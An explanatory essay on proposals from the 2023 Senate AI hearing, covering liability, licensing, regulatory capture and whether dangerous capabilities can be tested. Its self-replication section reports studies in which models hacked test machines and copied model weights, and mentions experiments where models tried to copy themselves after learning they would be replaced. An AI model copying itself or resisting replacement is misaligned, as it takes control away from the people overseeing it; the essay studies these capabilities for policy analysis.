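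Google was more open to changing the law, at least by 2024. It told the NTIA that developers, deployers and users share responsibility for safety and that updated liability frameworks could be useful, according to Communications Daily's *NTIA Fields Recommendations for New AI Liability Framework* (2024). NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) noted that much work was still under way to understand how existing law applied to AI.

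### A joke and a fake polling place

Hirono had the best objection to Montgomery's plan, which was that the same AI tool can write a funny joke or something "like an election fraud kind of a situation". She did not see how anyone could tell them apart in advance under a rule about uses. For example, a man who uses a chatbot to write jokes could also ask it for a polite message falsely saying that a polling place has moved, then send it to 50,000 voters.

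Under Altman's plan, an existing chatbot like this one probably would not need a license. Even if it did, testing it before release could not catch much, because a notice about a polling place is harmless when it is true. The license could require the company to watch for misuse. Altman told Klobuchar that OpenAI already monitored ChatGPT and could detect someone generating a lot of such tweets, even if generating one was fine.

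Precision regulation applies rules to the fraud but not to the joke. Montgomery told Coons that anyone using an algorithm in elections should have to disclose its data and performance. An honest campaign would comply, but the man behind the fraud would not file any paperwork. Under the plan, courts could still punish him afterwards under election or telephone law, whatever tool he used.

Something close to this happened in January 2024, when a political consultant named Steve Kramer arranged robocalls that used an imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage New Hampshire Democrats from voting in their primary. The Federal Communications Commission, an existing agency, fined him $6 million that September for falsifying the caller ID. It also got $1 million from the phone company that carried the calls. This response was quick for a government agency, and it supports Montgomery's argument.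 But a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025.

Under Hawley's plan, a voter who went to the wrong address could sue the man, the AI company or both. She would have to find out which model wrote the message, which the text might not reveal, and show that the message kept her from voting. Few lawyers would take that case for one voter, so she would need a class action. The company would reply that the man had lied to it and committed the fraud himself. If the voters won, other companies would probably monitor their chatbots more closely, but only long after the election.

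Each plan addresses part of the problem. I expect the existing agency to do best with a fraud like this one, if it can identify the sender. Hirono's objection is much more serious when the second request is for a weapon, because punishing the customer afterwards is then a poor substitute for preventing the harm.

### The first lawsuits

Lawsuits since the hearing have tested both Marcus's claim and Hawley's. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined, at that stage, to treat its output as protected speech.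 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle in January 2026, 15 months after she sued. That was much faster than the decade Marcus had cited, but a settlement sets no precedent for later cases.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. It introduced parental controls the next month, and in November Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Hawley could fairly cite both changes as evidence that the threat of lawsuits affects how companies behave, although regulators and legislators were also pressing the companies at the time.

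People have had less success suing over text that is merely false. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in June 2023 because ChatGPT had told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the story, OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and Walters could not show any losses.

All three suits relied on ordinary state law, as Altman had thought such suits could. Legislators have since moved somewhat closer to Hawley's position. In September 2025 he and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. California went further for companion chatbots. Since January 2026, people there have been able to sue the operators of chatbots that lack certain safeguards for at least $1,000 per violation. Another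 California law that took effect the same day stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which is close to what Montgomery meant when she told Hawley that "AI is not a shield".

### Damages larger than the company

The $100 billion that Hawley mentioned was a little less than IBM's market value at the time, and more than three times OpenAI's reported valuation. His threat was roughly limited to what a company was worth, because a court can order a company to pay more than that but cannot collect the excess, and shareholders normally lose no more than they invested.

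Suppose a company could take a safety measure that would reduce the probability of a disaster by Δp, and the disaster would do harm H. The measure is worth taking if it costs less than Δp × H. But if the company is worth W, and W is less than H, its owners save only Δp × W by taking the measure.

If a company worth $100 billion caused a disaster that killed a million people, the harm would be about $13 trillion, based on the $13 million per life that the Department of Transportation used in 2023 to weigh the costs of safety rules. Removing a one-in-a-thousand chance of that disaster would be worth up to $13 billion to society but only $100 million to the company's owners. Larger damages would not help, because the company could not pay the first $13 trillion. Lawsuits would be impossible in the extreme case that Altman wrote about in 2015, because nobody would survive to bring them.

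Hawley's argument was about financial incentives, and for a disaster that kills a million people, those are more than a hundred times too weak. They may be weaker still if the company expects to blame a terrorist who misused its model, or if it is close to bankruptcy and has little left to lose. Executives would still have other reasons to prevent such a disaster, because they have consciences and could die in it themselves.

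Congress could strengthen liability by requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them, although no insurer could cover $13 trillion either. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that a company pays for the risk it took while it still has money. This could work well if small accidents come first and plaintiffs can show how much worse they might have been, but it does nothing about a disaster that arrives without warning.

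The nuclear industry, Graham's favorite comparison, is subject to both licensing and liability rules. Operators must have a license, buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund for accidents, and federal law caps what they owe beyond that. Hawley soon stopped treating lawsuits as a substitute for an agency. The framework he and Blumenthal published in September 2023 included both an independent body to license advanced models and a private right of action.

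## The objection that licenses would protect the leading companies

Hawley preferred lawsuits because he did not trust agencies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he told the witnesses that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that this had been the pattern in America for 100 years. Marcus had raised regulatory capture earlier, when Welch asked about the perils of a new agency. He feared that Congress would appear to act while little changed, and that the rules would burden small companies so much that only big ones could comply.

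Hawley and Marcus both warned of "capture" but meant different problems. Hawley meant an agency that does what the companies want. Marcus was worried about small companies, which could lose out even if every official were honest and independent, because they have less money to spend on compliance. Other critics have accused OpenAI of asking for licenses in order to hold back its competitors, which neither man did at the hearing.

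These claims about cost, capture and motive need different evidence. Studies of industries that already require licenses can show whether fewer companies enter and whether prices rise. Evidence of capture would be an agency whose decisions favor the companies that lobby it or hire its staff. Evidence of motive would have to come from OpenAI itself, such as an internal memo or a habit of supporting only the rules that hurt its rivals. Licensing could reduce OpenAI's competition even if Altman was sincere in proposing it.

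### What Altman told the senators about competition

Booker worried most about concentration. He pointed out that Microsoft backed OpenAI, and that Google backed Anthropic and had its own products. Marcus told him there was a real risk of "technocracy combined with oligarchy", in which a few companies influence people's beliefs using data that no outsider has seen. GeekWire reported at the time that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied that his company controlled OpenAI and told CNBC that it had a noncontrolling interest.

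Blumenthal listed monopoly among the subjects the hearing had not covered, and said senators should remember that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger".

Altman raised the problem himself. When Welch asked about perils, Altman first said that regulation might slow American industry until China or somebody else moved ahead. He also warned of a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't", and said this was clearly one way regulation had gone. He wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, with startups, independent researchers and open-source projects exempt from licensing. They would still have to follow some rules, because a smaller model can also cause great harm.

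Booker returned to the subject in the second round and doubted that a technology this expensive could spread power widely. Altman answered that OpenAI already let other businesses build on its models cheaply, and he described rapid growth in new products. This didn't address Booker's question about who would be able to compete with OpenAI, because a startup that builds on OpenAI's model is a customer, and OpenAI can raise its prices or cut off the startup's access.

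### The critics who build open models

Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, wrote to the subcommittee three days before the hearing. It asked senators to protect open models, whose weights anyone can download. It argued that outsiders can make such models safer by inspecting them, and that open models foster competition and help the United States stay ahead. Altman and the company agreed on some points but differed over what should happen when an open model becomes as capable as the best closed ones.

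Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, compared requiring a license to train a model to requiring a license to write code. He thought licensing would concentrate power further.

Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had co-founded the research group Google Brain, went further in October 2023. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were spreading fear of extinction. He said lobbyists could use this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. He thought licensing combined two bad ideas: that AI could wipe out humanity, and that burdensome licenses would make it safer.

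The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture through lobbying. He predicted that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe.

Ng and LeCun also had commercial interests in how AI was regulated. Ng ran a fund that builds AI startups, and LeCun worked for Meta, which competed with OpenAI partly by giving its models away. Having such interests doesn't make either of them, or Altman, wrong.

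The investor Marc Andreessen had made the accusation about motive in a June 2023 essay, using the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they believed in them, while bootleggers profited when legal sellers had to close. Andreessen cast AI executives who would gain from barriers to entry as the bootleggers. The law can have the same effect on competition whatever its supporters' motives.

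Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, replied to Ng that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat to humanity's existence. That is a good answer to the suggestion that big companies invented the fear, but it doesn't address what a license would do to small companies. Altman responded to the objection on Twitter a few days after the hearing, saying that regulatory capture was bad and that regulators should leave models below the threshold alone.

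### A fixed cost and an exemption

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a license costs every developer, large or small, $20 million per model for tests, auditors and lawyers. Suppose also that Congress exempts any model that costs less than $100 million to build.

| Illustrative developer | Spending on the model | License cost | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $1 billion | $20 million | 2% |
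| Small, if there were no exemption | $50 million | $20 million | 40% |
| Small, with the exemption | $50 million | None | None |
| Growing, just above the threshold | $105 million | $20 million | 19% |

Without the exemption, the license costs the small developer $20 per user if it has a million users, and the large one 20 cents per user if it has 100 million. Waiting for approval could hurt the small developer more than the cost, since a startup may have only one product and enough cash for a year. With the exemption, the small developer gains an advantage because only its large competitor has to pay.

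The threshold could discourage small developers from growing. If a company planning a $95 million model spent another $10 million to improve it, crossing the threshold would add $20 million in costs. The improvement would cost $30 million in total, so the company might well decide to stay small.

French companies seem to stay small to avoid regulation. Many French labor laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a cluster of firms just below that threshold between 1995 and 2007, and estimated that the laws were as costly as a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

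Altman's exemption addresses Marcus's objection while a developer stays small, but it helps much less once the developer tries to catch up with OpenAI. How much less depends on the jump in model cost. A company going straight from a $50 million model to a $500 million one would pay only 4 percent extra for the license. Anyone building a rival to GPT-4 needed a lot of money with or without a license. Elon Musk announced his AI company, xAI, in July 2023 and later raised billions of dollars. A $20 million license bill would not have stopped him, but a regulator that took two years to decide might have.

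The threshold might also reach small developers without their growing. The falling compute threshold that Altman described to Ossoff would bring in more and more small companies, while the rising one in his June letter would gradually let them out. (Measuring either line is a separate problem.)

Congress could reduce the burden in other ways. The FDA, for example, can waive the application fee for a small company's first drug. An AI agency could base its fees on revenue, or run the tests itself at public expense.

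None of this would help an open model that crosses the threshold. In July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it presented as a rival to the best closed models. Meta could easily have paid for a license, but a strict agency might have refused one to any open model at that level, because nobody can recall published weights. Refusal could be right if the model were dangerous enough, but it would still leave the most capable models to companies that keep their weights private, which is what LeCun feared.

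### What happened in other industries

Economists have studied licenses for people far more than licenses for products. *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2019) compared areas on either side of state borders where one state licensed an occupation and its neighbor did not, and found that licensing reduced the number of people working in an occupation by 17 to 27 percent on average.

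Licensing can also raise prices. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier, Park and Wing (2016) studied changes in state laws on whether nurse practitioners may work without a doctor's supervision. Stricter laws raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3 to 16 percent, and the economists found no sign that looser laws made care worse. This is fairly good evidence that licenses can protect people who already have them, but it may not carry over to AI, because the harm from a bad checkup is limited and familiar.

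The cement industry is a closer comparison because a cement plant, like a frontier model, costs a great deal to build. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan 2012) uses a model of the American cement industry to estimate the effects of the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which introduced new operating permits. It estimates that the amendments made entering the business much more expensive and cost the cement market between $810 million and $3.2 billion in lost value. Existing producers gained in the model because they faced less new competition, although they would have appeared to lose if Ryan had counted only the cost of compliance. The estimate leaves out the value of cleaner air, so it doesn't show that the law was a mistake.

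*Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk medical device to the FDA waited 34 percent longer for approval, about 7.2 months, than the next company with a similar device. A regulator can therefore delay the leader more than the companies that follow, and under Altman's plan the leader would probably be OpenAI or one of its main rivals. But small companies were also less likely to go first, which fits the idea that they could not afford the wait. Approval times fell considerably once the FDA published clear guidelines.

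The best digital example of regulation favoring large companies is a privacy law rather than a license, the European Union's GDPR. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites before and after enforcement began in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent, mostly keeping the biggest ones, and concentration among suppliers had risen by 17 percent. The overall effect disappeared by the end of the year but lasted in advertising.

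Together, these studies make the claim about cost quite believable. They don't show how large the effect would be for a license that applied to perhaps ten rich companies. They also measure the costs of regulation to the market, whereas the case for licensing AI depends on the value of avoiding a disaster.

### Whether an agency would serve the companies

Capture has no agreed definition. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defined it broadly as the process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". Altman's testimony and Stability AI's letter would both count under that definition. The word is more useful if kept for cases where companies get a regulator to put their interests ahead of the public's.

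According to *Law Proofing the Future*, regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All of this was true of AI in 2023. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, many of whom work for the companies. One small example was Altman's public offer, prompted by Kennedy, to send him recommendations for who could run the agency.

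Some agencies seem to favor business. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared more than 30 federal rules with almost 1,700 public comments and found that comments from business influenced the final rules while other comments did not. Perhaps the businesses sent better information, but favoring a future employer is harder to excuse. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. An AI agency would recruit from a small pool of scientists, most of whom could earn far more at the companies it regulated.

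Opponents of AI companies would also try to influence a licensing agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central regulator partly because AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, media companies, universities and the health care industry. Those groups might push an agency to refuse licenses it ought to grant. Hawley worried that the regulated companies would control the agency, but it could also be too strict because it listened to their opponents.

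*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) is the most direct research on capture in AI policy. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials work on, in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine.

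The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. Ng and LeCun instead feared burdensome rules that the leading companies wanted. Both could happen at different times, since a company might favor strict rules for its rivals and oppose any that applied to itself.

Seventeen interviews are a small sample, and the counts show how many experts mentioned a channel of influence, not how well it works. The study recorded opinions about influence and did not measure whether any official changed a decision. It provides a good list of things to watch for but is weak evidence of how the proposed agency, which was never created, would have behaved.

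### What OpenAI stood to gain

OpenAI had a plausible commercial motive. It already ran a review process much like the one Altman proposed, so a license would have required fewer changes from OpenAI than from a newcomer. His plan also would not have affected GPT-4. By then, open models were a known threat to the leading companies. Twelve days before the hearing, the research firm SemiAnalysis had published a leaked memo in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting defense against competitors, and that open-source developers were catching up. The memo shows only what one Google employee thought and is not evidence of OpenAI's plans.

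There is also evidence against the accusation. Altman had called for government regulation of superhuman AI in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. In 2023 he repeatedly asked senators to spare small companies and open-source projects, the competitors he was accused of trying to stop. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, large technology firms in recent decades have seldom lobbied for new rules to keep competitors out and have more often taken advantage of existing rules.

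*Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Altman was urging Congress to reject mandatory approval before release and to fund government testing instead. People who believe he wanted licenses to keep out competitors have to explain why he gave up on them. He may have liked the idea only while it was unlikely to affect him, but it is just as possible that he changed his mind about what would work.

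The accusation about Altman's motives is therefore unproven. It would also matter little to a senator voting on a licensing bill, who would need to know how the bill would affect competition and safety.

### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. "No," Altman answered under oath. "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." When Altman confirmed this, Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer. Kennedy had asked only about income, so Altman volunteered the information about equity, which made him sound as if he had nothing to gain from the rules he was proposing.

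By the end of 2023, OpenAI had acknowledged on its web page about its structure that Altman held no equity directly but had an indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund. The fund had made what OpenAI called a small investment before he joined the company full-time.

The omission came up in court almost three years after the hearing. Musk had sued Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed the company's charitable purpose. Altman testified in Oakland on 12 May 2026 and confirmed the indirect interest, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged him on his answer to the Senate, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) also reported.

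Altman admitted he had not mentioned the fund to the senators. He said people understood what it meant to be "a passive owner of many venture funds", according to AIChief's *Sam Altman*, a rewrite of a TechCrunch report. Molo asked whether he had thought Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor. Altman's lawyers later filed a brief objecting to "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination, Tech Brew's *Altman’s day in court* reported, though Altman himself had confirmed that he did not mention the fund.

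Molo used Altman's Senate answer to attack his credibility as a witness, but the trial would not decide whether Altman had misled the Senate. Musk's claims included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

In 2023, Altman was also the legal owner of OpenAI's Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. OpenAI said this was a temporary arrangement to set the fund up quickly and later transferred control to Ian Hathaway, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. This does not contradict what Altman told Kennedy, because owning a fund that OpenAI runs is different from owning part of OpenAI.

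Altman's investments in OpenAI's business partners were worth much more. A document shown at the trial valued his stakes in nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI at more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. The largest was $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant. Helion and OpenAI first reached an agreement in 2024, a year after the hearing, but Altman testified that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion. He said he had recused himself from the 2024 deal on both sides.

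Altman's answer to Kennedy was literally true if "equity in OpenAI" means shares he held himself, but it left out something an ordinary listener would not have guessed. The fund probably gave him too little reason to propose a licensing agency. An executive with no shares still wants his company to win, and Altman's employees and investors would have gained from weaker competition whatever he owned. But Kennedy was trying to find out what Altman stood to gain, and Altman could have mentioned the fund in one more sentence.

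## Whether dangerous capabilities can be defined and tested

To run Altman's licensing scheme, an agency would have needed a threshold to decide which models require a license and tests to decide which of those are safe to release. Altman told Ossoff that a compute threshold would be easier to write and a capability threshold more accurate. He also said he worried about models that could copy themselves and escape, help create biological agents, or persuade people, and researchers have since measured all three capabilities.

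### Counting computation

Developers usually estimate training computation with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly the model's weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations to work out how that parameter should change, for a total of about six operations per parameter.

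Suppose a company plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters (5 × 10¹¹) on 20 trillion tokens of text (2 × 10¹³). Training will take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company would not need a license under a law that sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. An official could check the estimate against the chips the company rents and how many weeks it runs them.

A rule that estimates training computation from parameter counts must account for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, which many developers now build. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese open model, has 122 billion parameters but uses about 10 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate its training computation about twelvefold.

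Efficiency is a bigger problem. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given performance to a third each year, a developer could match our company's model two years later with about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a fifteenth of the threshold, while the original model was only a little below it.

A threefold yearly gain is close to the best-known estimate. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to 14 months. They used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. The table applies these rates to a model that first took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

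| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slow end of the range | 1.8 times | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | 2.8 times | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI, fast end of the range | 5.3 times | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

After two years, the highest and lowest estimates differ more than eightfold. An agency could lower its threshold on a schedule, as Altman suggested to Ossoff, but it would have to guess how fast. A single rate may also not fit every developer. In late 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued that much of the measured progress came from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones.

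Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) concluded in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a license based on computation may miss the models a regulator cares about. They cited a startup, ThirdAI, that claimed to match an older OpenAI model, GPT2-XL, with 160 times less computation. A company's claim about a 2019 model is not very strong evidence, but few dispute that newer models can match older ones with less computation. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 leading systems, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that open models were by then only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

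The institute still sees value in protecting the most capable systems, because even a short delay gives everyone else time to prepare. A license with a compute threshold could provide the same delay.

### Computation spent after training

The formula covers only a model's initial training on text. Developers then use more computation to teach the model to reason through problems, and the model uses more each time a user gives it a problem. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, because it focused more on the later stages of training. OpenAI has not published the figures, but if the estimate is right, the more capable model would have measured lower against a compute threshold.

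Other people can also improve a model without training it by building a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools and divide a job into steps. According to the AI Security Institute, the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a set of software problems by almost 40 percent over the best model with a basic scaffold. The institute's staff spent two weeks improving a scaffold for computer security tasks and gained nearly 10 percentage points. Their best scaffold also matched the performance of an unimproved one while using about 13 percent as much text.

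None of this work adds to the training compute total, so an agency that counted only training compute would miss it. Officials can still use a compute threshold as a simple first filter to decide which companies to ask for test results, but models below the threshold may still be dangerous.

### Self-replication

Altman gave Kennedy the example of testing whether a model can self-replicate. The AI Security Institute divides self-replication into smaller tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud company. Its staff reason that a model that cannot do all of these tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but they do not claim that a model that can do each of them could replicate.

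On 11 of the institute's 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The tasks are simplified versions of what a model would face outside the laboratory.

A model that scores 60 percent on the separate tasks involved in replication may complete the full process much less often. If replication took five steps in a row, and the model had an independent 60 percent chance at each, it would finish about 8 percent of the time. A model that could try again after a mistake would finish more often.

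*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The researchers told each model to break into another computer on a test network, copy a language model onto it and get the copy running. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts (6 percent). Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81 percent).

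These numbers come from easy targets that Air and colleagues built, each with a single weakness and no defenses. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. All the models were following instructions, so the experiment measured whether they could replicate, not whether they would try. The AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite other experiments in which models sometimes tried to copy themselves after learning that they were about to be replaced. Researchers had set up that situation, so those results don't contradict the Institute's finding.

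An open model with 27 billion parameters, running on a single chip, succeeded in 33 percent of attempts. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Even if its developer had trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the formula would put its training compute at about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below a licensing threshold of 10²⁶.

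Whether a model "can self-replicate" depends on what it has to break into. Claude Opus 4.6 would fail a safety test with undefended targets but might pass one with well-defended targets. Even if Congress had written Altman's phrase into a statute, somebody would still have had to specify the target, the tools, the number of attempts and the success rate at which a model fails. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI now treats self-replication as a research subject rather than a capability that can delay a release.

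### Biology

OpenAI had trouble applying its own biology threshold. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer, and classified it as "High" capability in biology, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A company can reasonably do that with its own product, but an agency that refused a license on the same evidence might have to defend the refusal in court.

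Guha and colleagues doubted that language models added much to the danger from pathogens. In 2023, students without a science background at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had spent an hour asking chatbots about causing a pandemic, and their teachers concluded that the answers would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. Guha and colleagues found similar pointers on Wikipedia. They wanted regulators to assess what a model adds to existing sources, and thought that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more good than controls on models. They also recalled that fears about amateur biologists around 2010 had largely not come true.

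The AI Security Institute has since made the comparison they asked for, at least for written work. It had people without a scientific background write a plan for a laboratory procedure with a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. This large effect considerably weakens the Wikipedia argument.

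A person with a feasible plan may still lack the laboratory skills to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The participants worked without teachers on five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

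The main measure was whether a person completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.759). People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

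The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would succeed, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

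Findings differ on whether heavier use of the model helps. In the institute's internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern in the cell-growing task. The institute has not published the numbers behind its claim, and the novices who used the model more may have succeeded because they were more diligent.

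Suppose Congress had required a license for any model that doubles a novice's chance of success in the laboratory. Hong's range includes both a doubling and no effect, so the agency could not have determined from the largest trial of its kind whether these models needed a license. A bigger trial might have settled this, but this one already took eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and the companies had released newer models by the time the results came out six months after it ended. An agency would have to rely mostly on written tests, which are quick but probably overstate what a novice can do in the laboratory.

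### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is the clearest of the three. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. To measure persuasion, the researchers took the change in these ratings and subtracted the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

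The AI models' human opponents included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm and 8.2 points further than ordinary people. A further eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, did not significantly improve the debaters' performance.

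The debaters were as persuasive as the AI when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. With those limits, an AI model made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without them. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at spotting false claims.

In another experiment, people had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

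When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had also agreed to conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much time.

A threshold set at "more persuasive than an expert human" would thus have covered commercial models that millions of people already used, as Altman's loosely worded example might have done in 2023. It is hard to say what level of persuasiveness is dangerous, because the same skill that raises money for children could spread lies about an election, and the damage depends on who uses it and how many people they reach. The result at human speed suggests another approach. Companies control the length and speed of replies, so an agency could limit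 both in political conversations without deciding whether the model itself is too persuasive to license.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose an agency runs a self-replication test 100 times and the model never succeeds. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.03. So the agency can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 percent, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero.

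Dividing three by the number of runs without a success gives an approximate upper limit on a model's success rate. To show that a model succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts, the agency would need about 3,000 runs without a success, and for less than once in a million it would need about 3 million. Low rates matter because customers may make far more attempts than the testers did. At a 3 percent success rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 300 successes.

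A test that finds no dangerous capability in one model is a poor guide to the next model, even from the same company. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 failed to replicate a model in all 85 attempts that it did not refuse, which puts its true success rate below about 3.5 percent. GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded in 12 of 36 attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble what will happen after release. A hundred runs with the same instructions show only how the model responds to those instructions, and an attacker will try others or use a better scaffold. The agency would therefore learn more by having skilled people spend a few weeks trying hard to make the model succeed than by repeating the same run thousands of times.

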